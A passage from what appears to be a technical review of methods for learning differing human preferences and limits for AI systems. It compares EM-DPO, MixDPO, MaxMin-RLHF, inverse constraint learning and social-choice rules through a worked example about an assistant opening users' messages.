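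The developers could learn a little about what the members will accept. If they made all 15 a new and much larger offer and everyone refused, up to 18% of similar users might still accept it, at the 95% confidence level.

The developers would learn very little about who the members are. If half of all users were over 60, the share of over-60s in the class would have to differ from the share among everyone else by about 27 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Splitting the sample wouldn't help much either, because each half would contain only seven or eight members of the class, which might then not reappear even if it were real.

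These data therefore support only the claim that some users probably object much more strongly than most and are common enough to justify a larger study. They don't support designing for "the 15%" as a known group with a known norm. To estimate the share to within three percentage points, the developers would need about 550 users if it were clear which group each user belonged to, and about 1,500 if membership were as uncertain as in the Norwegian experiment. In the meantime, they could present the original 15 users with the same offers again, along with larger ones and some that don't involve messages, to find out whether these users still refuse and what they are refusing.

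## How do value-learning systems use these models?

Developers of value-learning systems rarely have data as tidy as an econometric survey's. Their annotators compare long texts, the records often don't show who made each comparison, and a neural network has to learn which features matter. Their methods differ mainly in what can vary between people. Some divide people into a few groups, some let only the strength of preferences vary, and some estimate a separate position for each person. Related methods infer goals and limits from sequences of actions.

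### One model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, applies the latent class idea to reward models. It fits several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that annotator's comparisons. It then trains a language model to serve the group that would otherwise fare worst. As in latent class models, assigning each person wholly to one group can distort the estimated group sizes.

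Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, keep the membership probabilities instead and train language models without separate reward models. They also show that the common practice of asking each person to compare only one pair of responses can't identify how preferences vary, however many people take part.

Suppose an assistant could read all of a user's messages, only the senders' names, or nothing. Half of users want it to read as much as possible, and the three options give them utilities of 2, 0 and −2. The other half want the opposite, with utilities of −2, 0 and 2. Every pair of options then splits 50–50, exactly as it would if nobody cared. A choice from all three options reveals the difference:

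| Population | Read everything | Names only | Read nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues uses the same cancellation. In a two-option logit, the probabilities that people with one set of weights and people with the opposite weights choose a given option add up to 100%. So if 20% of users hold some set of weights and another 20% hold the opposite, their combined pairwise choices look like those of 40% who are indifferent, whatever the other 60% want.

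This is consistent with the theorem by Zhang and colleagues that pairwise win rates almost always identify a mixture of two groups, because that theorem assumes there are exactly two. With no restriction on the number of groups, the ambiguity arises whenever some people hold opposite weights. It would disappear if the analyst knew the sign of one weight for everyone. In the messages example, all users prefer a larger benefit, so no two of them can have exactly opposite weights. Chatbot responses usually have no feature that developers can safely assume everyone likes.

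For choices among three or more options, Chidambaram and colleagues apply Fox and colleagues' theorem on random-parameter models. One choice per person is then enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, provided people's weights are unrelated to the options they see. Pairwise comparisons also work if each person makes enough of them, but the number needed grows with the number of weights in the reward model, which may be very large.

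A 50–50 split can also occur because a forced choice hides answers such as "neither". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects these hidden answers or lasting differences between people. Adding a third response to the comparison doesn't settle the question, because an annotator who likes none of the three still has to pick one.

### Training the groups' models

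The training algorithm, EM-DPO, combines expectation-maximisation with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. For choices among three responses, the algorithm uses these scores as the utilities in the logit formula for several options.

The rest follows Train's procedure for a latent class logit, with a copy of the language model in place of each class's utility weights. The researchers first sorted the annotators into rough groups with a standard clustering method, so that the copies would not develop identically. In each round, the algorithm updates the membership probabilities and group shares, then trains every copy on everyone's choices, weighted by each annotator's probability of belonging to that copy's group. The researchers ran five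 rounds with Mistral 7B, a small open language model.

The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated users. One test, designed to contain the cancellation, used short phrases that describe personality traits, such as "act wild and crazy". Each user chose the phrase that suited them best. Some 30% had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite and 40% had a third. Each user made only one choice. The table shows how often the models ranked two phrases correctly:

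| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Accuracy, weighted by group size, is 58% for a single model, 58% for EM-DPO with two options and 60% for EM-DPO with three. It is 74% when the true groups are known, so three-way choices close only about a seventh of the gap. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to identification, since a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two. A simpler method, which clusters users by the text they chose, also improved slightly with three options.

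The other test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national opinion polls. The researchers simulated 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who answered 32 questions each. A simulated Mexican user, for example, had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, as in the poll. With 32 answers per user, two options could be enough. But EM-DPO's average accuracy across the four countries was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for a single model. EM-DPO was 2.9 points more accurate than the single model for Britain, the smallest group, and 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia.

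EM-DPO did better on reward margins, which measure how much higher a model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one. Its margins were 29% to 39% larger than the single model's, and larger even than those of models trained on the true groups. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found further structure within countries, but the simulation drew each answer from national figures, so there was no such structure to find. More likely, the models became more confident.

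Both tests also overstate EM-DPO's performance, because the researchers evaluated each group with whichever model suited it best. A deployed assistant would first have to work out which group a new user belongs to. The number of groups is also uncertain, since validation pointed to four in both tests even though the personality data contained only three.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) criticises EM-DPO as complex and lacking guarantees, and notes that identifying the types requires additional assumptions. It argues that training a single model for the average reward across types requires information about annotators.

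Some methods called mixtures assign components to individual comparisons rather than to people. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) does this, with component weights that can depend on the prompt. One component might specialise in medical questions and another in jokes, with every annotator contributing to both. The model averages over components within each comparison before multiplying across comparisons, which discards the evidence from each person's repeated choices. Such a model can still perform well with a varied pool of annotators. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports that its mixture scored about equally well on control tasks with 10 annotators and with 100, given the same total number of comparisons, while the scores of competing methods fell. This shows that the mixture tolerates disagreement, but not that a developer could use it to identify who disagrees.

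### How strongly people prefer

*MixDPO* also drops the groups, but lets one number vary. Ordinary DPO predicts that an annotator will choose the better-scoring response with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δ))

where Δ is the gap between the two scores and β is the annotator's sensitivity to it, which developers usually fix at 0.1. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and averages P over the draws. The training loss is −log of this average, summed over all the comparisons, and the training adjusts the distribution along with the language model. One version uses a lognormal distribution and 16 random draws per update. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula.

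Suppose β is 0.2 in half of comparisons and 1.8 in the other half. A gap of 2 then gives a probability of 79%, compared with 88% if β were always 1. The gap would have to be 5.8 to give 88% with these mixed values of β.

The researchers trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three sets of human comparisons. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment covers several cultures, though the researchers used only its English part. The third was Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won:

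| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points is for the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia, but the same version lost 11 and 17 points on the Anthropic data. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO, but its gain was statistically significant only on PRISM with Pythia. On Community Alignment, the gamma version gained nearly 12 points but still left Pythia slightly worse than before any preference training.

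MixDPO also examines how well the models fit different groups of annotators. With ordinary DPO, education groups with fewer annotators tended to have smaller preference margins, meaning that the model favoured their chosen responses less strongly. This didn't show in an average over all comparisons because those groups contributed few of them. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions of MixDPO raised the average margin, whether the average weighted every demographic group equally or every comparison equally.

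It isn't clear that this means minorities were better served. Averaging over β can by itself make the model widen its score gaps, as the example with a gap of 5.8 shows, and this raises margins for every group. The win rates don't settle the question either, because they come from a single automated judge and not from members of those groups.

A more basic limitation is that β is always positive, so the response with the higher score always has a better than even chance of being preferred. If the model scores opening a user's messages above refusing, it can represent users who only slightly prefer opening them, but not group B, who would accept an offer of b = 2 only 2% of the time. MixDPO acknowledges that it models differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

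The loss also draws β afresh for each comparison, regardless of who made it, so it can't learn that one annotator is consistently more decisive than another. The researchers use the variance of β to measure how much preferences differ in a data set. It fell faster on the Anthropic data than on the other two data sets, which fits the researchers' expectation that the Anthropic annotators disagreed less. But unclear prompts or careless answers could also keep the variance high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, treats annotators' consistency separately from models that give individuals or groups their own rewards.

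Even estimating the spread of scores may require extra data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean score and a variance, as distributional preference learning does. To make these identifiable, it adds coarse labels that record whether a response passes each of two quality thresholds. Existing data sets often lack such labels, but another reward model can generate them. The estimated disagreement then depends partly on how that model scores the responses.

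### A position for each person

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues proposed in 2024, describes each user's preferences with a short list of numbers. A neural network estimates these numbers, with a margin of uncertainty, from a few of the user's comparisons. The reward model takes them as input along with the prompt and response. This is close to Revelt and Train's method of locating a person on the population curve, except that a network learns to do the calculation and the analyst doesn't have to name the features. A new user only has to label a few pairs. The language-model experiments used simulated users.

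PAL, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), falls between modelling groups and modelling individual positions. It learns a few prototypes, each representing an ideal response, and treats every user as a mixture of them, such as 70% the first and 30% the second. A response scores higher the closer it is to the user's mixture. Because all users share the prototypes, the model only has to estimate a new user's mixing proportions from their comparisons. These proportions describe one person's position, whereas membership probabilities in a latent class model describe uncertainty about which class the person belongs to.

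*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which uses a similar shortcut. The method learns a few shared scoring functions and gives each annotator a weight for each. With five functions, the system estimates only five numbers for each new person, however large the network behind them. But five comparisons wouldn't be enough in practice, since people's choices are noisy, as Revelt and Train's simulations showed.

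Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones without retraining for each new person. They say this is fundamentally impossible for people unlike those in the training data if the model is given only their choices, even an unlimited number of them.

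Their proof covers the narrower case of a simplified one-layer transformer that averages a person's choices, each multiplied by the difference in features, and then applies a fixed linear formula. The average doesn't rise in proportion to the person's weights, so no single linear formula can recover everyone's weights from it. A more flexible method could, because enough varied choices by one person determine that person's weights, as Chidambaram and colleagues show.

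Sun and colleagues get around it by adding response times. They assume that a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. The stronger the preference, the faster this happens. If z is 1 for one option and −1 for the other, and t is the time taken, then

difference in utility = ½ × average z / average t

Response times could therefore help where choices are least informative, as with behavioural limits. At an offer of b = 2, a user who loses 6 units when the assistant opens their messages refuses 98% of the time, and one who loses 20 units practically always refuses. Their choices are almost the same, but under this model the second user answers about four times as fast. In practice, response times also include the time people take to read the question, and someone who refuses out of habit may answer as quickly as someone with a strong objection.

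The averages in the formula come from several people of the same type answering the same question, so the theory assumes that the analyst already knows who belongs together. Sun and colleagues tested the method on real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. They kept a few participants out of the training data and treated them as a new type. These are the accuracies of GPT-2, a small language model, for the new type:

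| Earlier choices shown | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The improvement comes from the method's first test on real disagreement, but the test was an easy one. Participants had rated every food before choosing, and the researchers gave those ratings to the model as features, so the input already contained much of what distinguished one person from another.

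Response times can also help, even when choices are anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines the two to estimate the population's average weights. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also tries to estimate average utility, but it uses choices alone and assumes that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. That assumption holds for a mixed logit with normally distributed weights but fails in the messages example, where a majority accepts the b = 2 offer although its average utility is negative. Because both methods estimate only averages, a developer could not use either to discover that group B exists.

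### Goals and limits in sequences of actions

People also reveal what they want through what they do step by step. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from such behaviour. In its maximum-entropy form, the probability of a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions, is

P = exp(total reward of the trajectory) / sum of the same expression over all possible trajectories

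This is the logit again, with trajectories as the options. When the demonstrators have different goals, the analyst faces the latent class problem. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) recounts that Babes and colleagues tackled this problem in 2011, using expectation-maximisation to cluster trajectories by the rewards that best explain them. Yang and colleagues later used the approach to sort students into subtypes from records of their learning. Like most such methods, it could handle only discrete features, of which they had 17.

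Early versions needed the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim (2012) used a Bayesian model that infers it, though this requires a lot of computation. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) introduces a method that instead groups similar trajectories first, without fixing the number of groups, and then learns a reward for each group. The method can add new kinds of behaviour without retraining everything, and it outperformed an earlier method, Ess-InfoGAIL, at both clustering and learning rewards.

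Neither a latent class model nor grouping by behaviour can separate people who refuse for different reasons. One person's behaviour may also change with the situation. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows for this by letting the demonstrator's goal change from step to step, depending on what they observe. That may suit conditional norms, but it drops the assumption that each person belongs to one stable type.

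A reward can only make an action unattractive, not forbid it, so inverse constraint learning looks for forbidden actions directly. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) explains the main idea, which is that an action is probably forbidden if the demonstrator didn't take it even though it would have earned a high reward. The paper also warns that earlier methods often forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do.

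Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, extend this to demonstrators with different limits. Their method, MMICRL, repeats these steps:

1. Estimate how often each type of demonstrator takes each action in each situation, and assign every trajectory to its most probable type.
2. For each type, learn a function that gives the probability that an action is permitted.
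3. Train a policy for each type that earns as much reward as it can within those limits, with an extra term that keeps the types' behaviour distinct.
4. Compare the policies' behaviour with the demonstrations and start again.

They tested MMICRL on four simulated robots. Each robot had two types with opposite limits, one barred from going too far forwards and the other from going too far backwards. Across the eight cases, the trained policies broke their limits in an average of 17% of runs, compared with 75% for a method that learned one set of limits for everyone. MMICRL's policies never broke a limit with two of the robots, but with the other two they did so in 25% to 55% of runs, which would be far too high for a limit that matters.

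MMICRL also recovered after the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the trajectories in the first round. In a preliminary driving test, one type kept at least 20 metres from other cars and another kept at least 40, and the learned policies mostly kept the right distances. But the method needs the number of types as an input, and it assumes that all types pursue the same reward.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that everyone shares the same limits but has different goals. Its method, MOCI, uses expectation-maximisation to find the groups and their rewards. Then, from the states that no demonstrator visited, it repeatedly forbids the one whose removal makes the demonstrations most probable, until the improvement falls below a threshold.

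The threshold matters because forbidding an unvisited state never makes the demonstrations less probable. It removes trajectories that nobody took from the sum in the formula, which makes the trajectories people took more probable. In the same way, when people always refuse something, a utility weight is pushed towards infinity. In a simulated grid where some travellers preferred grass and others rocks, MOCI correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also forbade some ordinary squares that nobody had happened to cross.

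Separating the travellers into two groups hardly changed the limits that MOCI found. Of the squares it marked as forbidden, 85.7% were truly forbidden with one group and 86.9% with two. Its error in recovering the limits was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, while two earlier methods had errors of 0.25 and 0.36 on a similar grid. MOCI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from something other than modelling different groups.

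Neither assumption fits the messages example very well. Suppose the assistant can finish a task quickly by searching a user's messages or slowly by asking questions, and group B always insists on questions. MMICRL could infer a limit for group B only if both groups cared equally about speed. MOCI could not represent the limit, because other users let the assistant search their messages, which rules out that state as a candidate limit. It would have to treat group B's refusal as a taste.

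### What each method needs and shows

The methods compare as follows. "Low score" means that a method can make an option very unattractive but cannot rule it out.

| Method | Data from each person | Can developers inspect the groups? | Behavioural limits | Disagreement in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several comparisons | Yes, one reward model each | Low score | Simulated |
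| EM-DPO (Chidambaram and colleagues) | One three-way choice or many pairs | Yes, one language model each | Low score | Simulated, partly from real polls |
| *MixDPO* | Anonymous comparisons | No groups | Low score for everyone | Real annotators |
| Variational preference learning | A few comparisons | No, only positions | Low score | Simulated |
| PAL | A few comparisons | Partly, through prototypes | Low score | Real and constructed |
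| In-context adaptation (Sun and colleagues) | 4 to 16 choices, with times | No groups | Low score | Simulated, and 42 real people |
| Behaviour-first clustering (Mone and colleagues) | Whole trajectories | Yes, as clusters | Low reward | Demonstrations of known types |
| MMICRL (Qiao and colleagues) | Whole trajectories | Yes | Separate for each group | Simulated |
| MOCI (Shah and colleagues) | Whole trajectories | Yes | Same for everyone | Simulated |

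Groups are harder to inspect in EM-DPO than in an econometric model. EM-DPO produces a language model for each group, and a developer has to prompt that model to find out what the group wants. A latent class logit would show directly that group B loses 6 units of utility when the assistant opens its messages.

The tests also leave a gap on norms, because none of these studies recovered different limits from real people who disagreed. MixDPO used comparisons by more than 1,500 real people but did not look for groups among them. The methods that infer explicit limits learned them from artificial demonstrators whose limits the researchers had chosen.

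When a decision has a few features that developers can name and vary, as opening messages does, an ordinary latent class model with repeated offers would take fewer resources and be easier to check than any method in the table. The neural methods are more useful when nobody can list the relevant features in advance, as with free-form answers to questions about politics or religion. With either kind of model, groups would be easier to find if developers recorded who made each comparison and asked some people to choose among three responses.

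## How should a system act once it knows the groups disagree?

Suppose a developer has found that 70% of users barely mind an assistant opening their messages and 30% strongly object. The developer still has to decide when the assistant may open them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open whether the goal should be the average utility, a subgroup's utility, each person's own utility or some robust combination. More choice data won't settle this, because these goals differ in whose losses count and by how much.

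### Class shares as moral uncertainty

One proposal treats disagreement in society as if it were doubt in a single mind. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, started from the philosopher William MacAskill's framework for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. That person scores an action under each theory, multiplies each score by their credence in the theory (the probability they give to its being correct), and adds up the results. Martinho and colleagues replaced theories with latent classes, credences with class shares and scores with utilities, so that the value of an action a is

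V(a) = Σ s(c) × V(a | c)

They applied this to the data from Chorus and colleagues' taboo study, with its 99 Dutch commuters, 16 transport schemes and 1,584 choices. Their model had three classes. The pooled weights below come from the supplement to *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, and the averages follow from the published estimates:

| Weight on an increase in | Financially driven (14%) | Want-it-alls (65%) | Efficient (22%) | Share-weighted average | Pooled |
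|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 | −1.20 | −0.98 |
| Travel time | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Serious injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 | −1.43 | −1.11 |
| Deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 | −1.07 | −0.79 |

Martinho and colleagues stopped at three classes because they thought four would be too many to interpret, although the four-class model had a better BIC (1,361.0, against 1,369.5 for three). Calculating the BIC with a sample size of 99 people instead of 1,584 choices would have widened the gap from 9 points to 25. The smallest of the three classes amounts to about 14 people.

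Martinho and colleagues then imagined two AI systems choosing policies for a society, one using the share-weighted average and the other using the pooled model. The two systems ranked the 16 schemes identically. Of 5,000 random pairs of schemes, they ranked only 85 (1.7%) differently.

Averaging the classes' utilities ranks options almost the same way as the pooled model does. Each class's utility is a weighted sum of the four features, so their average is also a weighted sum, with averaged weights. Here the averaged weights are all between 15% and 35% larger than the pooled ones, and increasing every weight by the same factor wouldn't change any ranking. The angle between the two weight vectors is 2.5 degrees, so they would rank about 1.4% of random pairs differently.

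By the same calculation, the financially driven class would disagree with the pooled model on about a quarter of pairs, the efficient class on a fifth and the want-it-alls on a tenth. The classes want different things, but averaging hides their differences. For example, the scheme that raises tax and travel time but reduces injuries and deaths ranks 4th for the want-it-alls, 10th for the financially driven and 12th for the efficient, while both AI systems rank it 7th.

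Pooling and averaging can differ much more when groups are further apart, as they are in the messages example. Treating shares as credences is also a problem, because a view held by 65% of people doesn't necessarily have a 65% chance of being right. Someone using MacAskill's framework could reasonably put most of their credence in a minority view. Martinho and colleagues argue that the system with three classes should generally be preferred, partly because its model explains people's choices better. The better fit is a good reason to believe the model's description of the groups, but it doesn't show that a system should act on that description by averaging.

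### Five rules for two groups

In the messages example, opening a user's messages has a utility of b − 0.5 for group A (70% of users) and b − 6 for group B (30%), where b is the benefit, and leaving them closed has a utility of 0. The table shows how large b has to be before each rule lets the assistant open them, and the average utility that results at b = 2:

| Rule | Opens messages when b exceeds | Average utility at b = 2 |
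|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Follow the pooled model | 0.97 | −0.15 |
| Maximise average utility | 2.15 | 0 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 6 | 0 |
| Follow each user's own class | 0.5 for group A, 6 for group B | 1.05 |

**Majority.** Everyone gets one vote, and nobody has to judge whether one person's objection is stronger than another's. The drawback is that strength never counts. At b = 0.6, the assistant would open everyone's messages, giving group A a gain of 0.1 and group B a loss of 5.4. (The threshold of 0.5 assumes that users vote according to their modelled utility. If the developers counted noisy answers instead, it would be about 1.40.)

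A pooled model needs the least data, and it works well enough when the groups' norms are similar. But nobody chose its value of 0.97 as a fair compromise, and testing the same users on different offers would have produced a different value.

**Average utility.** *The Sign Estimator* defends this rule by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities. The usual objection is that small gains for many people can outweigh a serious loss for a few. For example, at b = 2.5, the assistant opens the messages under this rule, although group A gains only 2 and group B loses 3.5.

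The average has a different problem when group B has a behavioural limit and would refuse any offer, because the estimate of w is then whatever value the software had reached when it stopped. The threshold is 0.35 + 0.3w, so it would be 6.35 if the software stopped at 20 and about 71 if it stopped at 236, as it did for one of the constants in Brown and colleagues' mosquito survey. The average therefore gives group B a veto whose strength depends on a software setting.

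The **worst-off group** rule chooses the option that is best for whichever group fares worst, and MaxMin-RLHF applies it to language models. It makes most sense when the harm is severe or irreversible and everyone else has a reasonable alternative. Its weakness is that any group, however small, gets a veto. At b = 5, the 70% of users in group A each give up a gain of 4.5 to spare those in group B a loss of 1, and the choice would be the same if group B were 0.3% of users. The rule would also give a veto to a class that appears in the estimates only because of chance or a confusing question.

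**Each user's own class.** If the assistant can treat users differently, neither group has to accept the other's norm, but the developers have to know which group each user belongs to. For a user whose probability of being in group B is p, opening the messages has positive expected utility when b exceeds 0.5 + 5.5p. For a new user, p is 0.3 and the threshold is 2.15, the same as for average utility. The threshold is 1.7 for a user who accepted only one of the offers b = 2 and b = 4, and 5.9 for one who refused both.

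The assistant could also ask the user. Assuming users know their own preferences, an answer is worth 1.05 units on average at b = 2, 0.60 at b = 4 and 0.30 at b = 5. Asking is therefore most useful when the groups' gains and losses nearly cancel, and the assistant can skip it when the benefit is very large or very small.

The more serious objection is that the choice also affects other people. A group A user may be happy for the assistant to read a conversation, but the friend at the other end gets no benefit and may be in group B. If the friend minds as much as a random user would, their expected loss is 2.15, so b would have to exceed 2.65 for the total gain to be positive. Some decisions, such as whether to build a road, can't be made separately for each user. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also warn that extreme personalisation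 can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers, although that is more relevant to political answers than to message settings.

### No common zero and no common unit

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* offers a more technical argument for averaging. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so an analyst could add any constant to all of one group's utilities without changing the predicted choices. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only way to combine the groups' utilities that keeps the ranking of options the same after such a change.

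The worst-off rule fails this test. At b = 2, opening the messages gives group A 1.5 and group B −4, while leaving them closed gives both 0, so an assistant following the rule leaves them closed. Adding 10 to both of group B's utilities makes them 6 and 10. Group A is then worst off under both options, so the assistant opens the messages. The average rises by 3 for both options, so a decision based on the average doesn't change.

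The developers can still use the worst-off rule if they measure gains and losses from what happens when the assistant leaves the messages alone, as the table does. That baseline is reasonable, but choosing it is a moral decision, and they can't estimate it from the data. The theorem also allows unequal weights, and the paper acknowledges that a policymaker might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

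The proof also assumes that a unit of utility means the same in every group. Choice data can't establish this, because an estimated weight combines how much someone cares with how consistently they choose. Suppose group B's threshold is still 6, but its members choose twice as consistently as group A's. The estimated utility of opening their messages becomes 2b − 12, and the threshold for average utility rises from 2.15 to 3.04. If they choose half as consistently, it falls to 1.47. Averaging therefore gives more influence to groups that choose more consistently, even though no user's own threshold has changed.

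Pooled training has a different bias. *The Sign Estimator* shows that when features follow a normal distribution, pooled training weights each person's utilities by the variance of their choices. People whose choices are nearly certain therefore count for less per unit of utility than people whose choices are less certain.

One way to correct for differences in consistency is to express everything in money, which assumes that a euro matters equally to everyone. In the Dutch transport data, the analyst would divide each class's weights by its weight on tax before averaging. Avoiding 100 serious injuries a year is then worth €435 a year in vehicle tax, compared with €358 if the analyst averages first and divides afterwards. Dividing first reduces the influence of people who feel costs more keenly, who may well be poorer.

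Asking people to rate options directly doesn't solve the problem either. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some annotators spread their ratings widely across a scale from 0 to 100, while others keep them close together. Correcting for consistency may also not be neutral. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in a data set about harmful prompts, the most consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher, out of 100, than the least consistent. Giving consistent people more weight would therefore make a system stricter about harm. In the paper's simulated panels of five annotators, drawing members only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

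### Learning the average from comparisons

Even if developers choose average utility as the criterion and accept a common unit, anonymous comparisons may not reveal that average. In the messages example, 57.8% of users accept at b = 2, and users' average utility is −0.15. The acceptance rate would be the same if all users were identical, each with a utility of 0.31.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves a general version of this. One of its proofs takes any population, makes everyone's preferences 100 times as strong, and then adds enough indifferent people to make up 99% of the new population. The average utility of every option is unchanged, but every comparison now splits almost 50–50. This works for any original ranking, so populations with opposite rankings can produce almost identical data. With any limit on sample size, no method can do better than guessing on all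 of these populations. Fox and colleagues' more positive result for random-parameter models avoids this problem by assuming that utility is linear in features that vary continuously.

Standard training also depends on which options the developers happen to compare, because it ranks them by Borda count. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of user give three responses these rewards:

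| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Standard training prefers response 2 to response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the order reverses when response 3 makes up 4%, even with unlimited data. The researchers looked for the same problem in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated from the answers. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

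Information about annotators helps, and the least demanding kind is a pair of comparisons by the same person. If people's answers to a repeated question match more often than chance, the analyst can estimate how much utilities vary and correct the training formula for that variation. The correction is approximate and works best when people differ only a little. In the messages example at b = 2, it would put the variance at 2.2, but the true variance is 6.35.

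The average utility can be recovered exactly if every type of user answers every comparison. The method keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Among these, the log-odds of unanimous acceptance equal the sum of everyone's utilities. In the messages example, a representative panel of ten users would have seven from group A and three from group B, so the sum would be 7 × 1.5 − 3 × 4 = −1.5. Dividing by ten gives the correct average, −0.15.

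But such a panel would be unanimous only about eight times in a million. The paper proves that, with more than three types, this kind of waste is unavoidable for any method that trains a language model directly on the comparisons and is sure to find the best policy. It recommends training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, a reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the true average in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training.

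Developers who know nothing about the annotators have to rely on assumptions, such as the symmetry behind the sign estimator. In a test on 200 simulated people, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the true average from about 12% to 8%. A latent class method also improved on standard training with two classes but did worse with three or five, so describing the groups in more detail doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of their average.

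Once developers know the whole distribution of types, they can pursue goals other than maximizing average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify this distribution under certain structural conditions. One alternative goal is to maximize Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. It ranks a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 above one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1, although the averages are equal. Like the worst-off rule, it needs a zero point for utility from outside the data.

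### Keeping several policies

Developers can try to keep every policy that some group would want instead of settling on one. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for someone without being worse for someone else. Pareto optimality alone decides very little in the messages example. It rules out opening messages when b is below 0.5 and leaving them closed when b is above 6, but both options are Pareto optimal in between.

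Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, use the idea to find a set of reward functions or policies when nobody has labelled the groups. Their method treats each comparison as a separate objective:

1. Generate a large set of random candidates.
2. Put the comparisons in random order. Keep only the candidates that rank the first pair correctly, then only those that also rank the second correctly, and so on until one is left. If no remaining candidate gets a comparison right, skip it.
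3. Repeat with new random orders to build up a new set, make small random changes to its members and start again.

Candidates that suit different groups can survive because each group's comparisons sometimes come first. The researchers prove that each group's best policy is Pareto optimal, but only if people answer without noise. Real answers are noisy, so a careless choice early in the order could eliminate the candidate that fits a group best.

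The researchers tested the method on the jailbreak comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. Averaged over the set, the reward functions scored the harmful response higher in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.1%. Using a low percentile of the scores reduced the rate to 15.0%, close to the 13.4% that the cautious version of distributional preference learning had achieved. Developers still have to decide which reward function in the set to use. The researchers suggest choosing one for each user based on a few of that user's comparisons, or using the whole set to check that no group does badly.

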